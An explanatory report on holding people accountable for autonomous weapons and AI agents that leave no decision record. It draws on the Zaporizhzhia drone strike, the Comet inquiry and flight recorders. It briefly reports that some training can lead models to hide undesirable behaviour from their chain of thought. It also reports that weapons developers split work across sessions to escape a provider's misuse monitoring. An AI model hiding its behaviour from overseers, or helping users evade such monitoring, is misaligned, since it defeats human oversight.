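# Accountability for autonomous systems that leave no record of their own decisions

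## What does it mean for a machine to leave no record of its decisions?

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with no antenna, and so no link to an operator, struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to Meduza's summary of New York Times reporting, *NYT* (2026).

The drone is an extreme case of an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Self-driving cars, some robots and AI agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools) are also autonomous systems. When a person causes harm, others can ask that person afterwards what they saw and why they acted, though the answer may be a lie. A machine can't testify in this way, so unless it stored or sent some account of what it sensed, chose and did, investigators have to reconstruct the decision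 from other evidence or go without an account of it.

### Accountability

In ordinary speech "accountability" can mean openness, good conduct or simply blame. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, found the word used so loosely that he proposed a narrower meaning, which this report adopts. Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Bovens was writing about European Union governance, but Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a near-identical definition to AI, and Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, build on the actor-forum relation in their review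 of 122 studies of applications that run on large language models.

The definition excludes some things that often pass for accountability. Publishing data is not enough, because publication alone does not oblige any particular forum to examine the data or anyone to answer for them. An actor who is free to stay silent is not accountable either. Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the possibility of punishment. Bovens agrees that it does, but prefers the milder word "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but may still secure redress.

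*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people harmed through blameworthy action almost always belong in the forum, meaning they are entitled to demand an explanation. This entitlement is weak in war because the people with the best claim to an explanation are often on the other side of the front and have no means of making anyone answer.

The machine does not fit the role of actor. As Kun observes of much present AI, people cannot question it, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. For weapons, a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) starts from this principle. The actor therefore has to be a person or a body, such as a commander, an army, a manufacturer or the company that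 put the system to work. The actor needs the machine's record as evidence to explain its conduct, and the forum needs it to check the explanation. Even a complete record does not help if no forum can demand it, and a forum can sometimes hold a commander to account with no machine record at all if the other evidence is good enough.

People want several things from accountability, though not always together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, write that after serious harm, victims and society want to understand what happened and why, and to know whether somebody's wrongdoing caused it. If so, they want that person condemned or punished. They also want the victims compensated and similar harm prevented. The same paper examines the "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed for it.

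Explanation, blame, compensation and prevention require different evidence. Blame requires the most, because it depends on what a particular person intended, knew or should have known. Compensation can require much less. Bo and colleagues note that a military's routine assessment after a strike can lead to an ex gratia payment, which is made without admitting a legal duty. Prevention can be pursued without blaming anyone. A British order on accident investigation made prevention the sole objective and ruled out any attempt "to apportion blame or liability". Such an inquiry can fully meet that objective without identifying anyone a bereaved family could hold responsible.

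### The four questions of an inquiry

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, give three questions that they say all accident investigations share: what happened, why it happened, and what can stop it happening again. That list has no place for a responsible person, which suits an inquiry devoted to safety. An inquiry that is meant to support accountability needs a slightly different list:

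- What happened?
- Why did the system do it?
- Who set the system up or let it act?
- Could anyone have prevented the harm?

The last item is about the past, unlike the safety investigator's version, which is about the future. Engineers may find a good fix after an accident without settling whether anyone should have seen the need for it before.

A decision log is a time-stamped record of a system's inputs, choices and actions. It helps with some of these questions much more than others, as the experiment by Winfield and colleagues shows on a small scale. In February 2024, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, volunteers acted out an accident involving a powered exoskeleton, a frame worn on the upper body that helps the wearer lift loads. A data logger took 12 readings a second. In the script, a warehouse worker wearing the suit gets into a scuffle with a colleague, who falls and hurts his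 back. The worker then carries on alone, against his manager's advice, until a box drops on his face and he is found unconscious. Two volunteer investigators, who had not watched the events being acted out, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the log.

The log was decisive about the falling box, because every reading went to zero at the moment of the accident, which meant the suit had lost power. For the scuffle, the log showed no arm movement by the suit, which suggested that the worker might not have pushed his colleague. But a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log, and the investigators would not commit to a conclusion. They also needed interviews to learn that the worker had ignored his manager and started without a supervisor, since no sensor reading could have shown either.

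This was a single staged event with a planned power cut, and an exoskeleton that follows its wearer's muscles makes few choices of its own. The event is fair evidence on the first question but rather weak on the second.

A log is probably the best single source for finding out what happened. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes that every robot continuously record its sensor inputs, the commands to its motors, its internal status and the high-level decisions of its software. If a delivery robot with such a log knocked someone over, an investigator could tell whether the camera missed the person, the software detected the person and drove on, or the software ordered a stop and the brakes failed. A witness on the pavement would have seen the same thing in each case, but the investigator would have different people to question.

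It is harder to establish why a system made a decision. In the robot example, the log usefully narrows the cause to one stage of the process. But if the software detected a person and drove on, people will also want to know why, and machine learning can make that difficult to determine. Bo and colleagues point out that users of a system that has learned from data can see its inputs and outputs, but not necessarily how it got from one to the other.

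A log helps show who set a system up only as far as it captures what people told the system to do. This is easier with AI agents, because a user's instructions are part of the agent's input. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) lists the ability to tie an agent's behaviour to specific user choices among the benefits of logging. Opinion on weapons is divided. Some state representatives told Bo and colleagues that an autonomous weapon carries out the intent of its users, who program it to attack a certain target under certain conditions, and that this makes it easier to link decisions to consequences. The opposite view is that the harm can be traced only to complicated code, which reveals nobody's intent. The first view seems right about the settings that a user enters before launch, provided that those settings survive. But the settings alone do not identify the officer who approved them, or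 the analyst whose mistaken report put the target on the list. In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) stresses how many such decisions lie behind any use of force, and how an error in one can affect all the rest. Outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, a general difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

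Whether anyone could have prevented the harm depends mostly on what people knew beforehand from tests, warnings and earlier incidents, and little of that would be in the machine. The log can also show timing, such as how many seconds passed between the first sign of trouble and the harm, and so whether a person with a stop button would have had any chance to prevent it.

### Kinds of record

The word "log" gets used for several things that an inquiry should keep apart.

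| Kind of record | What it contains | Where it usually is | Typical limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telemetry | Data that a system sends out about its state while it operates, such as position, speed or battery level | With whoever receives the signal | Needs a working link; may contain no decisions |
| Event data | A short stretch of measurements around a trigger such as a crash | In the machine | Little or nothing about what led up to the event |
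| Decision log | What the system took in, chose and did, with times | In the machine, or on the servers of the company that runs it | May not explain the choice |
| Records kept by people | Orders, test reports, software versions, manuals, maintenance notes | In offices and archives | Describe the system in general, or the plan, more than the event |

The drone in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so it could not have sent telemetry, but it could still have kept a decision log on board. A machine can also transmit its position every second without ever sending or storing the reason it made a turn.

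The distinction between telemetry and logs is not perfectly sharp. In the Bristol experiment, a small computer in the exoskeleton sent its readings by Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored them, so the same readings were telemetry during transmission and a log once stored. The location of the stored copy matters in practice to an inquiry, because a log on a laptop across the room survives if the machine is destroyed.

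A decision log records the choice a machine made as well as the physical facts around it. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted an open standard for a device or software module that securely records a robot's sensor data, actuator data (what the motors did) and control decisions. For AI agents the usual term is "activity log", which *Visibility into AI Agents* defines as a record of certain inputs and outputs of an agent. The company that deploys the agent and the provider of a tool it uses, such as a payment service, may each keep one. The deployer can see how the agent behaved overall, while the tool provider can see what happened to the tool. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, would add the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons and plans before acting. This is about as close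 as any current record comes to a machine's own statement of its reasons, though the same paper cites evidence that some kinds of training can lead models to hide undesirable behaviour.

The records that people keep are the most useful of the four for establishing who set the system up. The British government told the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that any weapon it fields should have an auditable trail of the decision makers and their assessments of whether the system suited the operation. People can keep this trail even if the weapon records nothing. Software versions matter too, because if nobody noted which one was running on the day, later tests may examine a system that behaves differently from the one that did the harm.

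### Five ways a record can be missing

"There is no record" can describe quite different situations.

- Nobody made it: a fault kept the exoskeleton's muscle readings out of the Bristol log, so there was nothing to recover.
- It perished with the machine: some of the AI-equipped drones that Russia sent against Zaporizhzhia exploded, Meduza reports, and any log aboard those would probably have gone with them, while others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact.
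- Newer data replaced it: a recorder with room for one hour of data, left running for two hours after a collision, no longer holds the collision.
- Someone has it and will not hand it over: investigators from outside a state generally depend, as Bo and colleagues note, on that state's willingness to share what it holds.
- It exists but does not explain the decision: a log from a weapon's target-recognition software holds a camera image and the label "vehicle", and nothing about how the software got from one to the other.

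Each of these cases calls for a different remedy. If nobody made the record, the designers or whoever set the requirements have to change the machine. Crash protection, or a copy sent elsewhere in time, guards against destruction. Preventing overwriting mainly requires enough storage and someone to switch the recorder off. If whoever holds the record refuses to disclose it, engineering can't help, and the forum needs legal power to compel disclosure. International investigators rarely have that power; the exception that Bo and colleagues give is an inquiry under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. An unexplained decision is in some ways the most awkward case, because the actor can hand over everything it has, in good faith, and the forum still won't know why the machine decided as it did.

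The five can also occur together, and a record may be only partly missing. In Bristol, for example, one group of sensors was missing from an otherwise usable log.

The first four are very hard for outsiders to tell apart. A family that asks an army for a drone's log and hears that none exists cannot know whether the drone never kept one or whether the log burned, was overwritten or is still on a server. The evidence that can separate these cases is usually a document from before the event, such as a specification, manual or test report, that sets out what the system was built to store and for how long.

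## What can investigators find out when the machine recorded nothing?

The Ukrainian investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to start from debris. Debris can reveal a good deal about a machine's construction and intended purpose, but it is much weaker evidence of what the machine decided in its last seconds.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reconstructed the attack for the New York Times from interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The weapon was a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Its operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. It travelled in a group of about six, and Meduza adds that none was transmitting radio signals. The officials and experts believe that its software picked an exact target, most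 likely propane tanks, when it was close to the station. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the drone failed to get around an apartment building, crashed into a wall and blew up near people sheltering there. The attack killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

The belief that software made the last choice comes from the wreckage of this drone and others that Russia sent against the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and they carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run AI models. The computer's data was not encrypted, so Ukrainian officials could read it. They told Kramer that they found terrain images, which let the drone follow landmarks, and code that showed which types of object it could recognise and attack, including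 propane tanks. The officials did not mention a flight log.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Nvidia identified the computer from photographs of two other drones, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article. Outsiders have only Ukrainian officials' word that the readable code is linked to the drone that killed three people, and Ukraine is a party to the war.

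Investigators can compare three explanations of the flight. A person could have flown the drone remotely, the drone could have flown to coordinates its operators set before launch, or its software could have selected the target near the end of the flight.

| Finding | Remote pilot | Fixed coordinates | Target selected by software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No antenna, no radio signals | Possible only over a cable | Fits | Fits |
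| Camera and Nvidia computer | Fits | Fits, if they were for navigation | Fits |
| Stored images of the terrain | Little use | Fits | Fits |
| Code for recognising propane tanks | Fits, if the pilot chose first | Little use | Fits |
| Crash into a wall near the station | Fits | Fits | Fits |

A remote pilot is the easiest explanation to rule out. Pilots control some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna, but the reported findings include no cable.

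It is harder to rule out that the drones were flying to fixed coordinates, as many ordinary drones do. DroneXL accepts that a missing antenna would not settle the question, but argues that a drone flying to coordinates would have no use for a Jetson. However, a Jetson can help a drone reach a fixed point when jamming has made satellite navigation useless. DroneXL itself describes an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, whose Jetson did this by matching camera frames to stored terrain images. The target code is better evidence against fixed coordinates, because it is hard to see why anyone would load a propane-tank recogniser into a drone that only had to reach a point on a map. Even so, Russia was still testing these drones, and developers can run a recogniser on a test flight without letting it steer.

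The readable code proves what the hardware could do, although DroneXL calls it proof of what the hardware "was doing". The wreckage is strong evidence that Russian developers designed these drones to pick their own final targets, and fairly good evidence that the fatal drone had this ability. It supports only a guess about that drone's last choice. The software may have selected a tank and steered for it with a building in the way, may still have been following landmarks, or may have mistaken something on the building for a target, and the drone would have hit the same wall in each case.

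Investigators can establish some of the human decisions more easily than the machine's. Whether the drone flew to coordinates or chose a tank, somebody on the Russian side sent it to a petrol station. The city's acting mayor told CNN, in figures that DroneXL repeats, that Russian drones hit petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, so this was not an isolated choice. The commander of the city's air defences said the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them. If he is right, the people running the tests expected mistakes and still flew over an inhabited city. A court could ask about the choice of petrol stations and the decision to test over a city without knowing what the software selected, but nobody has publicly named the people it would need to question.

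### The 2024 test near Bakhmut

By contrast, someone on the launching side has described an earlier attack by Ukrainian drones, but there is hardly any physical evidence of it.

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a single trial two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the interview, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what the company called "Terminator mode", searching for targets and attacking them without a person's approval. They sent back no video or other data. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said. People later flew piloted drones over the area to see what had happened and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous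 Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, and says Ukrainian military officials did not answer the magazine's questions.

So even the side that launched the drones had to infer the result. A later flight can show bodies and a burnt-out truck, but it can't easily show when the men died or which weapon killed them, since other weapons were in use on this heavily contested stretch of front. It also can't show what each of the ten drones attacked, or whether any of them flew over a person without attacking. Investigators probably can't find out whether either soldier was already wounded or trying to surrender, which could decide whether the attack was lawful. Nor could the later flights be used to test Kokhanovskyy's boast that "everything" in the area would be dead, unless somebody had counted who was there beforehand.

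How far to believe a manufacturer is a matter of judgement. A drone maker has an interest in describing its product as deadly, but Tom's Hardware notes that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, so the story was also awkward to tell, which makes it somewhat more credible. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to about the middle of 2024 and discusses its importance under the condition "if confirmed". By November, some accounts no longer included that caveat. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons and cites the test and the Zaporizhzhia strike as established killings. The journal's wording is closer to the evidence for the 2024 test, though a treaty may well be a good idea on other grounds.

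### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An official document describes a still earlier case, in even less detail. In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the United Nations (2021) on the arms embargo against Libya. The panel wrote that during fighting there in 2020, remotely operated combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, had hunted down one side's convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

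This passage may not describe an autonomous killing, though many people have since cited it as the first one. Because of the word "or", the sentence would be true even if piloted drones had made every attack. The remark about connectivity describes only what the weapons could do, and an operator may use a link with a weapon that can work without one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. The maker, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

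A reader cannot tell which source supports the sentence about the Kargu-2, because a single footnote to the panel's account of how the war changed lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two policy papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The passage shows that the panel believed one side had these weapons and was using them, but it gives no date, place or victim for an autonomous attack.

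This is less of a failure than it may seem, because the panel was investigating who had supplied arms to whom. For that purpose, a weapon's type and origin matter more than who or what selected its targets.

### How the Comet inquiry did without a flight recorder

Investigators have reached firm conclusions about a machine that left no record when they had enough wreckage and a second machine of the same kind. The best-known example is the inquiry into the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service. On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. On 8 April, another Comet, G-ALYY, crashed near Naples. Neither carried a flight recorder.

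British naval vessels and Italian trawlers first searched the seabed off Elba, about 500 feet down, with underwater television cameras and grabs. They brought up 70% of the aircraft's structure and 80% of its engines, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*. Experts at the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then fitted the pieces together on a wooden frame.

The engineers also put a third Comet, G-ALYU, into a giant water tank to test it "until destroyed", in the words of a newsreel commentary preserved by Learning on Screen. They pumped water in and out of the cabin to repeat the pressure changes of many flights in far less time than flying would take. Because water compresses very little, the cabin tore without exploding when it gave way, so they could examine the break.

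The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the investigators' reasoning, which had five steps:

1. The tank test had demonstrated that the cabin had little resistance to metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, so an aircraft as old as the one lost off Elba ran a definite risk of failure.
2. The cabin was the first part of that aircraft to fail.
3. The failure in the wreckage was of the same basic type as the failure in the tank.
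4. Fatigue was consistent with all the circumstantial evidence.
5. The aircraft's only other defects had played no part, as the wreckage demonstrated.

Only the first step came directly from the test. The second and fifth came from the wreckage, and the third required both the test and the wreckage. The Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* describes one piece of the wreckage, including the cracks around two hatches in the roof.

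The Naples accident gives some idea of how much the tank test could establish by itself. The aircraft was of the same type and the same test applied, but nobody could salvage the wreck. According to the minister's summary in Hansard (1955), the record of the British parliament, the court gave no positive answer and found it "at least possible" that the cause was the same.

Lawyers at the inquiry also noticed a weakness in the test. The tested cabin had lasted more than three times as long as the aircraft whose loss the test was supposed to explain. The Press Association's *Comet Inquiry* reports that Percy Walker, the head of structures at Farnborough, agreed under cross-examination that the cabin in the tank had not failed before the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours. The Comet lost near Naples had flown about 2,700. Counsel asked whether Walker would have thought a failure at 2,700 hours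 probable from that test alone. Two airframes built to the same drawings do not crack at the same age, and Walker considered the known failures as well as the test when he concluded that the cabins' total life would be "very short indeed".

De Havilland had also tested copies before the accidents. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how the company loaded sections of the cabin to twice their working pressure. The company and other experts believed that a cabin which survived this would not fail from fatigue in service, but the accidents proved them wrong. The company had known that every test is "to some extent a compromise", because a laboratory can seldom reproduce all the conditions of service.

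A test on a copy can substitute for a record if the copy matches the lost machine in the relevant respects, the test reproduces the conditions of the event, and investigators have physical evidence from the event to compare with the result. At Elba they had the fracture, but at Naples they had no such evidence, so even a good test could identify only a possible cause.

### Replaying recovered software

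This method suits software better than metal in one way, because a correctly copied file is identical to the original and doesn't age. The gap between 9,000 hours and 2,700 therefore has no equivalent in software. Investigators who recover a drone's target recogniser can replay it, which means running it again on recorded or reconstructed inputs to see what it selects. Replay shows more than reading the code, which may list the types of target without showing how the software tells them apart.

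In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, investigators recover the recogniser from a drone that struck a petrol station. They have no camera images from the flight, so they build a digital model of the street and simulate 1,000 approaches to it, varying the height, direction, light and weather. The recogniser picks the fuel tank in 930 of them, and a pump, a parked vehicle or nothing in the other 70.

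The 93% is the proportion of the investigators' invented approaches in which the recogniser picked the tank, not the probability that the drone chose the tank on the day. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 approaches came in low past an apartment building that hid part of the forecourt, and that the recogniser picked the tank in only 15 of those but in 915 of the other 950. The relevant figure is then 30% if the real drone came in low past the building, and about 96% if it came from any other side. Without evidence of the route, the investigators cannot tell which figure applies, and the overall 93% mostly reflects how many low approaches they decided to include.

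Running more invented approaches would make the 93% figure more precise but would add no information about the real approach. With 1,000 runs, the margin of sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points either way, and 10,000 runs would cut it to about 0.5. Most recognisers always give the same answer to exactly the same input, and on the day there was one sequence of camera frames and one result. The 93% therefore reflects the investigators' ignorance of those frames more than any randomness in the machine. If the drone had stored the frames in a decision log, a single replay might have been enough.

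Replay also assumes that the recogniser was in control. Replay suggests that the drone would hit the tank about 93% of the time if the recogniser was steering, but a hit would be about as likely if the operators had entered the tank's coordinates and the navigation was good. A hit therefore gives investigators no reason to prefer either explanation. It would be more informative if they knew that the operators had entered other coordinates, such as the middle of the forecourt, because then only the recogniser would have directed the drone at the tank.

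The comparison with the Comet is weakest here because a choice of target leaves no mark on the hardware, whereas fatigue leaves a crack that investigators can match with one produced in a tank test. The nearest equivalents are the point of impact and the last part of the flight path. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone hit a building on the way, so investigators can infer little about its intended target from the point of impact.

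Replay is better evidence about the people who released the software than about one flight. If a recogniser picks a parked vehicle in 40 of 1,000 realistic approaches, its developers could have found this out before launch by running much the same test. That tendency bears on whether somebody could have prevented the harm. Investigators would still have to establish that their copy of the software was the same version as the one on the drone that did the harm, which is uncertain if they took it from another drone in the same wave. They would also have to be able to read it, and encryption on the Jetson could have kept the Ukrainian investigators from the target code altogether.

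### Evidence that other people hold

The missing inputs sometimes exist elsewhere, because a drone flies through places that other people are watching.

Satellite images are useful for detecting large objects that stay in place, but much less useful for small weapons and short events. In the Libyan investigation, the UN panel listed satellite imagery as its evidence for the transfer of six air-defence missile systems. But when 17 civilians died in explosions in or close to their homes near Tripoli on 3 June 2020, the panel's images left no doubt about the bombardment, yet their resolution was too low to identify the type or origin of the weapons. People on the ground can also time their work to avoid satellites. The panel found that crews at Libyan ports stopped unloading during the 90 minutes of each day when commercial satellites passed over, or worked only at night.

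Video from a bystander's phone or a security camera could show the direction, height and light of the actual approach, which the replay example lacked. It might also help investigators tell whether the drone was flying to fixed coordinates. A drone that turns late towards a tank, or follows a moving vehicle, is probably responding to images from its camera. A steady course would be harder to interpret, because a drone could fly straight either to fixed coordinates or to a target it had selected early. In a war, such video may not exist or may not reach investigators. In Libya, the panel counted a crackdown on social media by both sides among the obstacles to its work.

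Parts can lead investigators back to suppliers. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same kind of Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated its manufacture to March 2025. The missile could not have been assembled before then, which was well after Western countries had restricted such exports to Russia. Tracing the computer further is harder. Nvidia says that it does not sell the computers in Russia, that resellers offer them widely, and that it cannot follow each device. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. Investigators need sales and shipping records, but the holders may not provide them. The UN panel's requests for shipping documents mostly went unanswered,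 and the panel found Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates in repeated breach of their duty to cooperate. Even complete records would identify the computer's buyer, who is unlikely to be the person who chose the target.

The people who write the software know more about its purpose than any supplier of parts. Kokhanovskyy described his work voluntarily in an interview, but two years late. Developers can also leave an account unintentionally if they use an AI company's tools to write the software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group, probably Russian freelancers, who used the company's Claude models from mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic does not connect this project with the drone used in Zaporizhzhia, and nothing in its description suggests a connection.

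Anthropic observes that governments, UN panels and outside investigators used to uncover such work from recovered hardware and public sources. In this case, it could instead look at what the developers had asked for while they were working. They had designed the software to select targets and order detonation without a person's approval, and had included "person" among the types of target. Their requests were direct evidence of a design decision and existed before any attack, while wreckage seldom provides comparable evidence of what the designers intended.

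A provider's records still give only a partial view. The developers said that Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry, had funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this. The company judged that they were a small freelance team, not a state entity. It saw them test the software in simulation and load code onto real circuit boards, which is some way short of use in combat. Some of the weapons developers in the report split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose, and one, in China, also ran a model on an internal network, where Anthropic would not see the conversations. The records also belong to the provider. Anthropic banned the accounts and published a summary that names none of the developers. A court or a victim's family that wanted the underlying conversations would have to get them from the company.

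## What do flight recorders show about how a record supports accountability?

Unlike the Comet inquiry, some inquiries could not establish the cause of a crash without a flight recorder, a crash-protected device that stores an aircraft's flight data or cockpit sound. On 10 June 1960, a Fokker F27 airliner crashed while landing at Mackay in Queensland, killing 29 people. According to *Black box flight recorders*, a fact sheet by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the board of inquiry could not reach a definite conclusion about the cause and recommended recorders for every airliner. The Australian government made them compulsory the next year.

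Airlines and accident investigators have long worked with flight recordings. Much of what they have learned is about who may use a recording and for what purpose, which matters to accountability about as much as the recorder itself.

### What the recorders store

Large airliners carry two recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. The eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the current US regulation, requires 88 measurements for airliners built after 19 August 2002 and three more for the Boeing 737. Many aircraft record more than this minimum. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020) gives more than 1,500 measurements for a new Boeing 737-800 and more than 2,800 for the Airbus A380.

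The US list separates commands from results. It includes the pilots' inputs to the controls, the force they applied, and the position of the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. If the nose drops, investigators can see whether a pilot was pushing it down or trying to pull it up. The recorder also stores whether the autopilot was on and which mode it was in. Airlines have to keep the documents needed to convert the stored values into ordinary units, because the raw file is hard to interpret without them.

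The voice recorder has four channels: one for each pilot's microphone, one for other crew, and one for a microphone that picks up the general sound of the cockpit. Investigators can often work out engine speed from the noise on the last channel, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a guide by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States.

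Both devices record in a loop, overwriting the oldest data. The flight data recorder keeps at least 25 hours and has to run only from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll. Voice recorders kept 30 minutes when they came into use in 1966, and later 2 hours. They run for as long as the aircraft has power, including on the ground after landing.

Manufacturers usually put the recorders near the tail, which tends to suffer least in a crash. EUROCAE, a European standards body, sets the survival tests and published its latest edition as *Minimum Operational Performance Specification for Crash Protected Airborne Recorder Systems* (2023). The Canadian and Australian agencies give these figures from earlier editions:

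| Test | What the memory unit must survive |
| --- | --- |
| Impact | 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds |
| Penetration | A 227 kg weight falling 3 metres |
| Crushing | 5,000 pounds (about 2.3 tonnes) for 5 minutes |
| Intense fire | 1,100 °C for 1 hour |
| Slow fire | 260 °C for 10 hours |
| Deep water | The pressure at 20,000 feet (about 6,100 metres) for 30 days |

Each recorder also has a beacon that sends a sound signal under water, for 90 days under the standard the Canadian agency describes. Even so, the ATSB notes that crashes sometimes destroy recorders.

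### Recordings that stop too early or run too long

None of these tests covers the recorders' power supply, which seems to have been the problem on Jeju Air flight 2216. On 29 December 2024 the Boeing 737 struck birds near Muan in South Korea, landed on its belly, overran the runway and hit a concrete structure that supported navigation antennas. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. According to the preliminary report, as cited by Good Morning America, the control tower warned of birds at 08:57:50, both recorders stopped at 08:58:50, and the aircraft hit the structure at 09:02:57. The recordings therefore lack the last 4 minutes and 7 seconds before the impact.

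A prominent theory is that the recorders stopped because the aircraft lost all electrical power, according to AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash*. The Korea Times (2025) cites media reports that the aircraft lacked a backup battery, which would have kept the voice recorder running for more than nine minutes. That would have covered the whole gap, though only for sound. South Korean officials said they could still establish the cause of the crash from other data. Investigators are considering whether the crew shut down a working engine. If the crew did, the missing minutes could have shown whether the pilots noticed the mistake and tried to correct it.

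On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and two hours of newer sound replaced the recording of the emergency.

The NTSB found the cause without the cockpit recording. Somebody found the panel in a Portland garden, and its condition showed that four bolts had been missing before it moved. Boeing's factory workers had opened the panel during a repair, but Boeing could find no record of this. In June 2025 the board attributed the accident to inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, not to any particular worker. The missing factory paperwork mattered far more than the missing cockpit sound in determining who left out the bolts.

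Overwriting is a particular problem after events that an aircraft survives. A catastrophic crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the recording, but after a lesser event somebody has to remember to switch the recorder off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, explains this in its *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) and reports that the NTSB counted 14 events with lost recordings between 2003 and 2018, and at least 14 more by January 2024.

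A near miss in San Francisco in July 2017 led the NTSB to ask for longer cockpit voice recordings. An Air Canada crew lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recording had been overwritten. The NTSB still identified several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of what the pilots perceived or how they made their decisions.

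The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016. It applies to commercial aircraft over 27,000 kg built after 1 January 2021, and the European Union has a similar rule. In the United States, the NTSB asked for 25 hours in 2018, Congress passed a law in May 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule on 2 February 2026.

The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice of 10 August 2026, sets out which aircraft must carry a 25-hour recorder and by when. Airliners built since 16 May 2025 must already have one. The requirement also applies to new aircraft with 29 or fewer seats that already have to carry a voice recorder, from February 2027 for heavy aircraft and February 2029 for lighter ones. Existing airliners have until 16 May 2030, and the FAA can enforce that deadline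 without making another rule.

Technology does not explain the delay. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorders on the estimated 23,273 existing US aircraft that carry one would cost about $582 million, or $25,000 each. A 25-hour loop would almost certainly have saved the Alaska recording but would have made no difference on the Jeju aircraft.

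### Keeping the safety inquiry apart from blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention contains ICAO's rules for accident investigation. Like the British order on accident investigation, it makes preventing accidents the only objective of an investigation and excludes assigning blame or liability. It also requires investigators to be independent of the aviation authorities and keeps their work separate from any court case. A state may release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other purposes only if a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

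In Bovens's terms, such an inquiry is an incomplete forum, because it can question and judge but cannot impose consequences. Courts, regulators and employers have to impose them, and the law restricts their use of cockpit recordings.

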